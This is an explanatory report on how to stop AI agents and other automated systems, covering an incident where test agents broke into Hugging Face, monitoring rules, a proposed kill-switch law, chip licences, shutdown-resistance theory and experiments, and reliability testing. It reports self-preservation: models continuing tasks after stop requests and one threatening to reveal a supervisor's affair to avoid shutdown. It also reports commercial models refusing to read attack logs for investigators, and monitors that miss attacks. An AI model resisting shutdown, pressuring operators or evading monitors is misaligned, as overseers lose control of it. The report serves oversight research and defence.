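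Saved files linked the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's records also contained the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had wiped everything as soon as it stopped the agents, making the connection might have taken much longer.

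Hugging Face used AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the sequence in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the logs were full of attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines. An owner who plans to use AI to read logs after a shutdown should check in advance that the model will accept them.

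### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read agents' written reasoning and actions, and intends to cover every model connected to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the people paged cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

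The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but the rule would have required it to stop unless somebody could show that it was safe to continue. If OpenAI had applied the rule to the alert of 19 July, the pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. However, that alert came from a different kind of monitor, so the rule might not cover it.

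A pause also has to reach every agent. OpenAI is building tools that halt tests across the company by type of agent, type of work or evaluation. It is also building a system that ends a test if nobody on call answers a page. It has narrowed the network access of its research systems and added controls that the agents' machines are not supposed to be able to change.

Even with a thirty-minute limit, the 200 order-handling agents could take 36,000 actions while staff decided, and another 36,000 if the notification also took half an hour. The limit is best treated as the longest staff may take to decide. Where a pause does little harm, as with the payment agent, staff should pause at once and investigate afterwards.

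The rule also depends on an alert. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and knew what its monitors needed to find. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. An owner should therefore also set fixed limits, such as a maximum number of actions an hour, that stop an agent even if its behaviour looks harmless.

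### Stops in commercial agents

Most companies buy their agents, so they depend on the controls that the seller provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Browser agents offered only limited ways to intervene during a task, according to the index's *Further Details*. They operated at the top two of five levels of autonomy, where the user at most approves or watches what the agent does. Business agents reached the third level or higher once companies deployed them.

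Staufer and colleagues relied on documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. Some agents may therefore have controls that their makers never described, and a documented control may not work. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries but sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A buyer can at least ask how to stop one agent, how to stop all of them, what happens to tasks under way and who can start them again.

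Salesforce's MuleSoft, like CrowdStrike, sells a separate stop for agents. According to Axios, its "Agent Kill Switch" can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The levels are useful because staff will hesitate less to stop one session than a whole account. The company also claims that the stop works even if an agent tries to evade it, but a buyer would want to see that tested.

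The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Many businesses will find this too strict, since the most valuable tasks often involve customers' records or money. But it limits the harm an agent can do even when every attempt to stop it fails, because the agent cannot reach anything important.

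### A government power to order a shutdown

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would impose no duties unless enacted.

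Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to limit or disable a system. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill would also require companies to report serious failures and let the government limit a system before ordering a full shutdown, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident*. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual technology revenue and models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Смертельна кнопка для нейромереж*, which cites Politico.

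Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough against an intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal requirement as sufficient for safety and do no more.

The July incident supports his doubt about speed. The agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face by 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July, so no official could have known before then which company to send an order to. The duty to keep a working shutdown could have been more useful. OpenAI needed ten days to find every version of the model and was still building company-wide halt tools in August. A company that had to prove in advance that it could stop everything would probably have found those gaps earlier.

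The bill also applies only to the developer. A developer can shut down a model it hosts, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Ordering a developer to shut down a popular hosted model, however, could stop thousands of customers' agents at once, most of them harmless and some partway through important work.

### Off-switches in chips

An off-switch in the hardware could stop copies of an agent that neither its owner nor its developer can find. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. A chip would stop, whatever software it was running, if the licensing authority refused to renew its licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that the think tank accepts they would need to withstand sophisticated attempts to get around them.

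One objection is the cost of building tamper-resistant circuits into every advanced chip and running the licensing service for as long as the chips were in use. Chips already sold without the circuits would keep working. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree on the requirement, since otherwise buyers could turn to suppliers who left the circuits out.

Abuse is harder to prevent with engineering. A government that controlled the licences could shut down a rival country's data centres or a company it disliked. A thief who obtained the authority's signing keys might do the same, or license chips that should have stopped. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each refusal of a licence would make abuse less likely, but it would slow a real emergency stop.

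The switch would make every licensed chip depend on one licensing service. If licences lasted five minutes, a longer outage would stop all the chips, including those that hospitals and power companies relied on. 30-day licences would make an outage almost harmless, but a dangerous system could run for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it. At 6 actions a minute each, the 40 missed agents would take more than 10 million actions in 30 days.

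Chip licences are therefore poorly suited to stopping an order-handling system or a runaway test, where most of the harm occurs within minutes or hours. They would be most useful against a system that has kept running for weeks on machines whose owners cannot or will not stop it. Long licences would be acceptable then, and would give a court time to review a refusal to renew them before any chips stopped working.

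## Stopping software that may act to stay running

In the cases so far, stops failed because of faults, delays, shared parts or intruders. An AI agent might also act to prevent or delay its own stop, which researchers call shutdown resistance. Perez sees this possibility as one of the differences between capable agents and escalators, process plants and railways. An agent could resist simply because it chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, even if it has no fear or consciousness.

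Suppose the agent that pays 1,000 invoices plans ahead and ranks its actions by how many invoices end up paid. If an employee stops it at 10:30, when it has paid 600, the count stays at 600 instead of reaching 1,000. Actions that make a stop less likely therefore rank higher, for the same reason that a faster connection to the bank would. This can happen only if the agent can represent the stop in its planning and has some action that affects it. The water-tank program can't do either, so it may fail to stop, but it can't act to keep running.

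Researchers use "prefer" and "believe" to describe how such a system ranks outcomes and what probabilities it uses, without implying anything about experience. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment in which programs learned games by seeking out unfamiliar situations. They learned to avoid dying even when death only returned them to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar.

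### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a system would leave its off switch alone. In its model, a robot's goal is to benefit the person in charge, but it is unsure what that person wants. The robot can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

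Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

A fully informed person would allow the good action and veto the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

A robot does better with a working off switch because the person's decision whether to use it gives the robot information it lacks. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) proves that waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the robot than deciding alone if the person always chooses correctly, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

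If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting falls to

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 only if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot therefore has reason to defer even to a rather poor supervisor, but much less reason if it starts out more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
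|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure that its action is right has no reason to wait for a supervisor who errs one time in twenty. If it is overconfident, it will bypass the off switch in the cases where the person most needs it. A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an underconfident robot does less useful work.

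People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the person wrongly vetoes the good action 12 per cent of the time but allows the bad one only 2 per cent of the time, waiting is still worth about 6. At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues extended the result by showing that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever form its beliefs and the person's errors take. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that this work models an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option. They prove that, with two more realistic kinds of human error, the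 robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants.

They also identify a problem with a common way of training language models, in which people choose the better of two answers. Someone who cannot rank the answers still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. A system that learns from these choices will treat the person as less reliable than they are, which weakens its reason to defer to that person.

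The game also assumes that the robot and the person make a single decision, that the person knows what the robot proposes, and that the robot loses nothing by waiting. In the example, a robot that lost more than 6 by waiting would act at once. It also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

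The most demanding assumption is that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. An agent that ranks its actions only by the number of invoices paid has no uncertainty that the employee's decision could resolve, so the result gives it no reason to avoid interfering with the stop. Even a robot that does aim to benefit the person may have reason to disobey. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Smitha Milli and others showing that a robot with a good model of an imperfect person can sometimes do more good by acting on that person's underlying preferences than by following orders.

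### What interruptions teach a learning system

A system that learns by trial and error might come to avoid being stopped, without planning to. For example, a cleaning robot might earn 3 points for cleaning the lobby and 5 for cleaning the workshop. On half its workshop visits, a supervisor orders it out before it can start, so it earns nothing.

A learning method called Sarsa estimates the value of a step from what the robot actually does next. It learns that entering the workshop is worth 2.5 points on average, so the robot starts to prefer the lobby. If the robot finds a back door that the supervisor does not watch, Sarsa will learn that this entrance is worth 5 points, and the interruptions will have taught the robot to avoid supervision.

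Q-learning, another standard method, values a step by the best action that could follow it. It gives both entrances a value of 5, because cleaning the workshop is the best next action whether or not the supervisor allows it. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer the back door.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call a learner safely interruptible if it still ends up learning the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. In their definition, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, an operator interrupts the learner with a probability that rises towards 1 over time, but is low enough at first for the learner to get experience of the task. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible if the learner keeps trying different actions, and that a designer can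 easily modify Sarsa to be so too.

The result is useful for designers who train a system while people are interrupting it, but it covers only what the system learns from those interruptions. A planning agent that already has a model of what a stop button does could rank plans that avoid the button highly, even if no one has ever pressed it.

### Thornley's theorems and a reply

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether a designer can build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest this is hard.

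Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button if the agent does not interfere. The agent can lower this chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. If it values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, the expected value is 7 if it does not interfere, 9.4 if it lowers the chance and 4.6 if it raises it. The agent therefore lowers the chance. If the two values were swapped, it would raise the chance instead.

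The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between staying on and shutting down. Even if a designer makes the two exactly equal in value, a small change in circumstances can give the agent a preference. Suppose shutting down is exactly as good as staying on and paying 10 invoices. Any agent that is useful for paying invoices must prefer paying 11 to paying 10, so it will prefer staying on once there is one more invoice to pay.

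According to the abstract of an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem*, more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the shutdown button. For example, if an agent produces one unit of value a day and values each day's work 10 per cent less than the previous day's, running indefinitely is worth 10 units to it. It would give up at most that much to avoid a shutdown that was otherwise certain. If it values each day's work only 1 per cent less than the previous day's, it would give up as much as 100 units.

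Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics of Thornley's theorem but doubts that it supports fears of an AI catastrophe. His main objection is that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that continuing would do harm, or because the agent gives weight to people's wishes. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about interfering after a request.

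How much a request to stop changes an agent's belief about its action depends on how confident the agent already was. In the off-switch game, suppose the person errs 10 per cent of the time and presses the switch. For the robot that began 70 per cent sure the action was good, the probability that it is bad rises from 30 to 79 per cent. Carrying on is then worth about −14, so the robot stops. For the robot that began 99 per cent sure, the probability rises only from 1 to 8 per cent. Carrying on is still worth about +7.5, so this robot would ignore the request unless it also valued obedience.

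Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which suggests that trained agents will probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with good performance in training, however strangely that goal applies elsewhere. Thorstad replies that modern models generalise much better than this assumption implies. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

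Thorstad is right that none of these theorems shows that a catastrophe is likely. But an operator can worry that a stop will fail without expecting a catastrophe. Thornley's result shows why a competent agent might reduce the chance of a stop before anyone requests one, and Thorstad's reply depends on the agent responding to people's wishes in a particular way, which an operator cannot assume.

### Changing what the agent prefers

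Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task. Under an ordinary points system, obeying a shutdown instruction might score 1,000 points and each paid invoice 1 point. An agent with 400 invoices left would obey, but one with 4,400 left would score more by carrying on. Under strict priority, the agent compares options by obedience first and considers invoices only to break ties, so no number of invoices can outweigh obeying the instruction. The agent prefers shutting down only when the person has asked for it, so it has no reason to seek shutdown at other times.

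This would work if a designer could build it, but Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such a preference is hard to learn from examples of people's choices. Strict priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that put the chance of obeying above everything else might spend all its time checking for stop messages, since each check could slightly improve that chance. The designer would have to tell it to ignore small differences, which would again allow some trade-offs.

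Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in small grid games, where they collected coins and could press a button that delayed the end of the game. The agents learned to choose almost at random between game lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time available.

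Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields nine, an agent that picks each length half the time averages five coins, while an ordinary learner gets nine. This loss is serious when the agent has to manage its own running time, but it should matter much less when a separate program decides how long the agent runs, as with an expiring permit.

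Conitzer considers making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI would work inside a deliberately weak inner barrier, with a button beyond it that shuts the AI down. An outer barrier would be as strong as possible. An AI too weak to reach the button would work on its assigned task as a second-best goal, while one with dangerous abilities would break through the inner barrier and switch itself off. For example, if developers worry about an AI gaining unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits.

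His informal proof that this prevents dangerous AI needs strong assumptions. Every dangerous ability must come after an easier one that lets the system reach the button. Developers must try out a system with the easier ability before they build a dangerous one, and that system must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer warns that they might instead strengthen the inner barrier so they can get their work done. An AI could also seek shutdown in a harmful way, or do damage while preparing for it.

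The proposal deliberately drops Thornley's requirement that an agent should not try to cause its own shutdown. That may be acceptable for testing an AI whose abilities nobody yet understands, but, as Conitzer recognises, it is a poor choice for a service people depend on, because the AI might find a way to switch itself off after years of useful work.

### Experiments with unfinished tasks

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive experiment so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They had thirteen leading models work through a list of maths problems, requesting one at a time. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request would run a program to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

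The models had instructions to finish the problems and none to allow the shutdown, which makes these rates less surprising. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when they told it that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2 per cent when they told it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

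Benavoli and colleagues report that most models also resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which normally take precedence over the user's. A designer would naturally put a shutdown rule there, so this result is a reason not to assume that the rule will work.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) argued that the models were responding to ambiguous instructions, not trying to preserve themselves. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained how to comply with the shutdown. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more in that case.

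This is good evidence that the models were mainly trying to finish their task. Grok 4 often resisted even after the researchers had stated which instruction should take priority, which suggests that ambiguity is not a complete explanation. The cause matters less to an operator than the outcome. People in a hurry write ambiguous messages, as Summer Yue did when OpenClaw was deleting her emails, and an agent that continues because it misunderstood still has to be stopped by other means.

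A model can also resist shutdown by putting pressure on the operator. In a test Anthropic published in 2025, its Claude 4 model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Neither this test nor the maths problems show how often models would resist in ordinary use, because researchers designed both to create a conflict between shutdown and another goal.

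Other researchers have asked whether AI models protect one another, including Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. This matters when one model supervises another, because a supervisor that protected the model it was supervising would not be an independent safeguard.

### Stop requests to newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of recent models. It inserted stop requests into 150 recorded tasks and work sessions and tested how seven models responded. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released since June 2026.

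The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask the harness to verify by digital signature that the request came from the trusted operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests based on repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6 per cent of those based on command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4 per cent of those based on real developers' conversations (SWE-chat).

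The researchers had also run a smaller set of tests without signatures. In a further 32 tests per model, they hid a false stop request in data that the agent read while working. The command-line results show how much both changes mattered:

| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
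| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a model will ignore some real stop requests if it is strict about which ones it accepts, and obey some false ones if it is lenient. Fable 5 rejected nearly all the false requests but failed to comply with almost a quarter of the real ones. With signatures available, it complied with every real request in the command-line tests. Authenticating requests also protects the service, because otherwise anyone who can get text into an agent's input might be able to stop it.

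Signatures did not solve the whole problem. In the tests based on developers' conversations, 61 per cent of failures came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request but postponed stopping because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another test, it took the budget warning as a reason to work faster. Doubt about the request was the most common stated reason in the command-line tests, although the reasons models give may not be the real causes of their behaviour.

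In most of the failures in the software-repair and command-line tests, the model issued another command for its task without openly refusing. A monitor that checked only for refusals or requests for more time would miss these failures.

The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they come from a narrower test than Schlatter's experiment. Biyani and colleagues measured what models did after a request arrived. They gave the models no opportunity to prevent the request or interfere with the mechanism, and they blocked the models' task commands. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a request would score as fully compliant. All the tasks came from software engineering, and the tests cannot show how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training.

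Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged at least 0.95 for the software-repair and command-line tests but 0.79 for the developers' conversations, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to genuine use. The 1.4 per cent failure rate from those conversations may therefore be the most realistic of the three, although it too comes from only 50 sessions.

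### What training for compliance can add

Training agents to stop when asked is worthwhile even when operators have a separate way to cut them off. An agent that complies can first save its work, wait for a bank's reply and report which sub-agents it started, but an abrupt cut-off prevents all of this. The training should also reduce how often operators need to cut agents off.

Compliance is not reliable enough to be the only way to stop agents. If the company with 200 order-handling agents asks them all to stop, a failure rate of 3.6 per cent would leave about seven running. At 0.3 per cent, there would still be a 45 per cent chance that at least one kept running, assuming that the agents fail independently. But agents that share a model and a task may misread the request in the same way, which would leave many running.

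An independent cut-off reduces this risk only if the agent cannot interfere with it. Suppose that an agent ignores 1 per cent of stop requests, and that the cut-off fails on 2 per cent of demands for unrelated reasons. Both then fail on 0.02 per cent of occasions, or 1 in 5,000. But if the agent has also disabled the cut-off in a tenth of the cases where it ignores a request, the figure is

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.12 per cent

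which is about six times as high, because the two failures are no longer independent.

A designer can still use both by starting the category 1 stop suggested for the payment agent with a request to finish. A cooperative agent uses the waiting time to finish cleanly. If the agent is still running when the time is up, the stop ends it, provided that the agent cannot reach the timer or the program that enforces the time limit.

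An agent that obeys a shutdown instruction may still leave something running. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) allows for this by modelling the agent's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, which includes any sub-agents. Even if an agent has been trained to comply, operators therefore still need to do a final check for anything left running.

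## Testing that the stop works

A designer who claims that a stop fails on no more than 2 per cent of demands, or 1 in 1,000, needs evidence for the figure. The most direct evidence is a long run of tests in which the stop works every time.

If a stop fails with probability p on each demand, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose a buyer wants to be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 1,000. The run then has to be long enough that a stop with exactly that failure rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing it:

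(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The buyer therefore needs 2,995 tests without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the failure probability:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests without a failure | Duration at ten minutes a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months |
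| Fails less than once in 100,000 | 299,572 | nearly 6 years |

A stop that fails once in 2,000 demands, half the failure rate the buyer allows, still has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. The tester can plan from the start to allow one failure, but then needs about 4,740 tests. The tester cannot validly repair a fault and continue the old count, because the earlier passes belong to a different version.

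The tests also have to resemble real demands. Three thousand tests run at midday would never reveal the midnight fault in the water tank's time limit, but 100 tests started at random times of day would have an 89 per cent chance of finding it.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has roughly an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, if the assessor has no other evidence. The same holds for the number of times a system is called on to act, so a stop that has passed 3,000 tests has about an even chance of working on all of the next 3,000.

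An assessor who wants even odds that the program will run for a billion hours without failure must therefore watch it for about a billion hours, or start out believing that it is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible grounds for that belief, including the program's structure, the quality of its development and the trend in its failures. They concluded that combining such evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but not claims nearly strong enough for the most critical systems.

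In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement typical of flight control, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system would take an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

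They also tried extrapolating from the improvement as developers remove faults. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as the developers removed six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight-control requirement, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely needs to act and is quick to test. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot supply inputs much faster than real use does. If a program handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check even the one-in-a-billion requirement in 16 days.

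Many stops come close to this exception. A stop that is needed twice a year and fails once in 1,000 demands will fail when needed about once in 500 years, and three weeks of testing can support that claim. The limits on testing are much more serious for software that runs all the time. These limits also explain why Littlewood and Rushby based their argument for very reliable pairs on the probability that a simple backup is perfect.

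According to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but describes very high reliability as hard to demonstrate this way. For a stop that people rarely use, that level starts at 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and demonstrating it would take seven months at ten minutes a test. A designer who needs a stronger claim should probably add a second, different stop instead of testing the first for years.

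### Parts that fail between tests

Repeated passes show that the stop worked during the tests. But hardware wears out, and nobody notices the wear in an idle stop until the next test or emergency.

Suppose a relay fails at a rate of λ per year and stays failed until a test reveals it. At time t after a test, the chance that it has failed is about λt. This rises steadily from zero to λT at the end of the interval T, so the average over the interval is

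λT / 2

At 0.1 failures a year, yearly tests give an average failure probability of 5 per cent, and monthly tests give 0.4 per cent.

Testing every day would seem better still, but a test often puts the stop out of action for a while. If each test disables it for an hour, the two contributions are:

| Test interval | Hidden failure | Out of action for testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5.0% | 0.01% | 5.0% |
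| Monthly | 0.42% | 0.14% | 0.55% |
| Weekly | 0.10% | 0.59% | 0.69% |
| Daily | 0.01% | 4.17% | 4.18% |

The best interval in this example is about 17 days. The owner can avoid the trade-off by switching off the machine during the test or by keeping a second stop ready.

A test also has to cover every part of the stop. Suppose staff press the button each month and check that a light comes on, but never check that the contacts cut the motor's power. If a fifth of all failures are in those contacts, the contacts fail at a rate of 0.02 a year. Over ten years without a full test, the average probability that they have failed is about 10 per cent, and the monthly button test does not reduce it.

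### The Salem reactor trips

In February 1983, the automatic shutdown of Unit 1 at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey failed twice in four days. The power that held up the reactor's control rods ran through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop into the core and stop the reaction.

*LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two devices that could open each breaker. The undervoltage trip acted when it lost power, so it was fail-safe, at least electrically. The shunt trip acted when it received power. The automatic protection system signalled only the undervoltage trips, while the manual control operated both devices.

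On 25 February, with the reactor at 12 per cent power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the automatic system signalled a shutdown. The latches in both undervoltage trips stuck, so neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, and the shunt trips opened the breakers.

The same failure had occurred three days earlier, at 20 per cent power, but that time an operator happened to press the manual control three seconds after the automatic signal. The reactor shut down, and nobody realised that the automatic trip had failed until staff re-examined a computer printout on 26 February. A test that operates both devices together can hide a failure in the same way, because it passes as long as one of them works. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) therefore told operators of plants with these breakers to test the undervoltage trip separately from the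 shunt trip, and gave most of them 24 hours to do so.

The breakers' manufacturers had also encouraged confidence in them by citing their long use outside the nuclear industry. But an official told an NRC meeting that this experience was with the shunt trip, not the undervoltage trip, so it was evidence about the wrong device.

In 1983, the NRC's staff had to decide whether Salem could restart. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) attributes the breaker failures mainly to wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance. The station had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. It tested each breaker's undervoltage trip every two months, but the staff judged this testing ineffective because of the number of failures. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) later used operating records to judge the repairs.

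More frequent tests might still have missed the problem. Both breakers opened correctly on 20 February, two days before they first failed together. The λT/2 formula assumes that a failed part stays failed until somebody tests it, but a sticking latch can work one day and jam the next.

Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, applied the formula to a target of 3 failures in 100,000 demands. Plants of this make had had one complete failure in about 250 reactor-years, a rate of 0.004 a year. Setting 0.004 × T/2 equal to the target gives a test interval, T, of about 6 days.

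The memo then treated the breakers as independent, each with a failure rate of 0.095 a year. The chance that both have failed at time t is (λt)², which averages λ²T²/3 over the interval, and the target then allows about 35 days. (Multiplying the two averages would give λ²T²/4, which is too low because both breakers are most likely to have failed near the end of the interval.)

The difference between 6 and 35 days comes largely from assuming that failures are independent, but Salem's two breakers had just failed together because of the same neglect. The memo called both calculations preliminary and supported a 30-day interval, down from 62. On the single-system figures, a 30-day interval gives a failure probability of about 1.6 in 10,000, more than five times the target. Testing every six days would also have had drawbacks. The staff rejected a proposal to test the shunt trips weekly because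 of the extra wear. Houston also warned that someone might fail to restore the system properly after a test, and that during a test, a single fault in the remaining logic could block an automatic shutdown.

Changes to what the station tested probably mattered more than the interval between tests. Before each startup, staff now had to test the undervoltage trips, the shunt trips and the manual switches separately, unless they had done so in the previous 24 hours. Every month they had to test and time the undervoltage trips. Every six months they had to measure the force that each undervoltage trip produced and the force needed to open its breaker. If the trip produced less than twice the force needed, they had to declare the breaker inoperable. Measuring this margin can reveal a weakening latch before it fails, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do.

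The new undervoltage trips had to pass 25 tests by the manufacturer and then ten more at half-hour intervals after installation. The pauses presumably gave a sticky latch time to settle, so that one test did not free it for the next. But 35 passes show with 95 per cent confidence only that a device fails on fewer than about 8 per cent of demands, so the station also needed the maintenance and the second device.

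The NRC's staff also checked whether operators could act in time. They reviewed an analysis of the worst case, which showed that the pressure would stay within its design limit if operators tripped the turbine within about a minute and a half of a loss of feedwater. In a walk-through of the control room, they found that an operator could complete the necessary actions in less than half a minute. They also noticed that at least ten status lights on a panel the operator would need to read appeared to have burnt-out bulbs.

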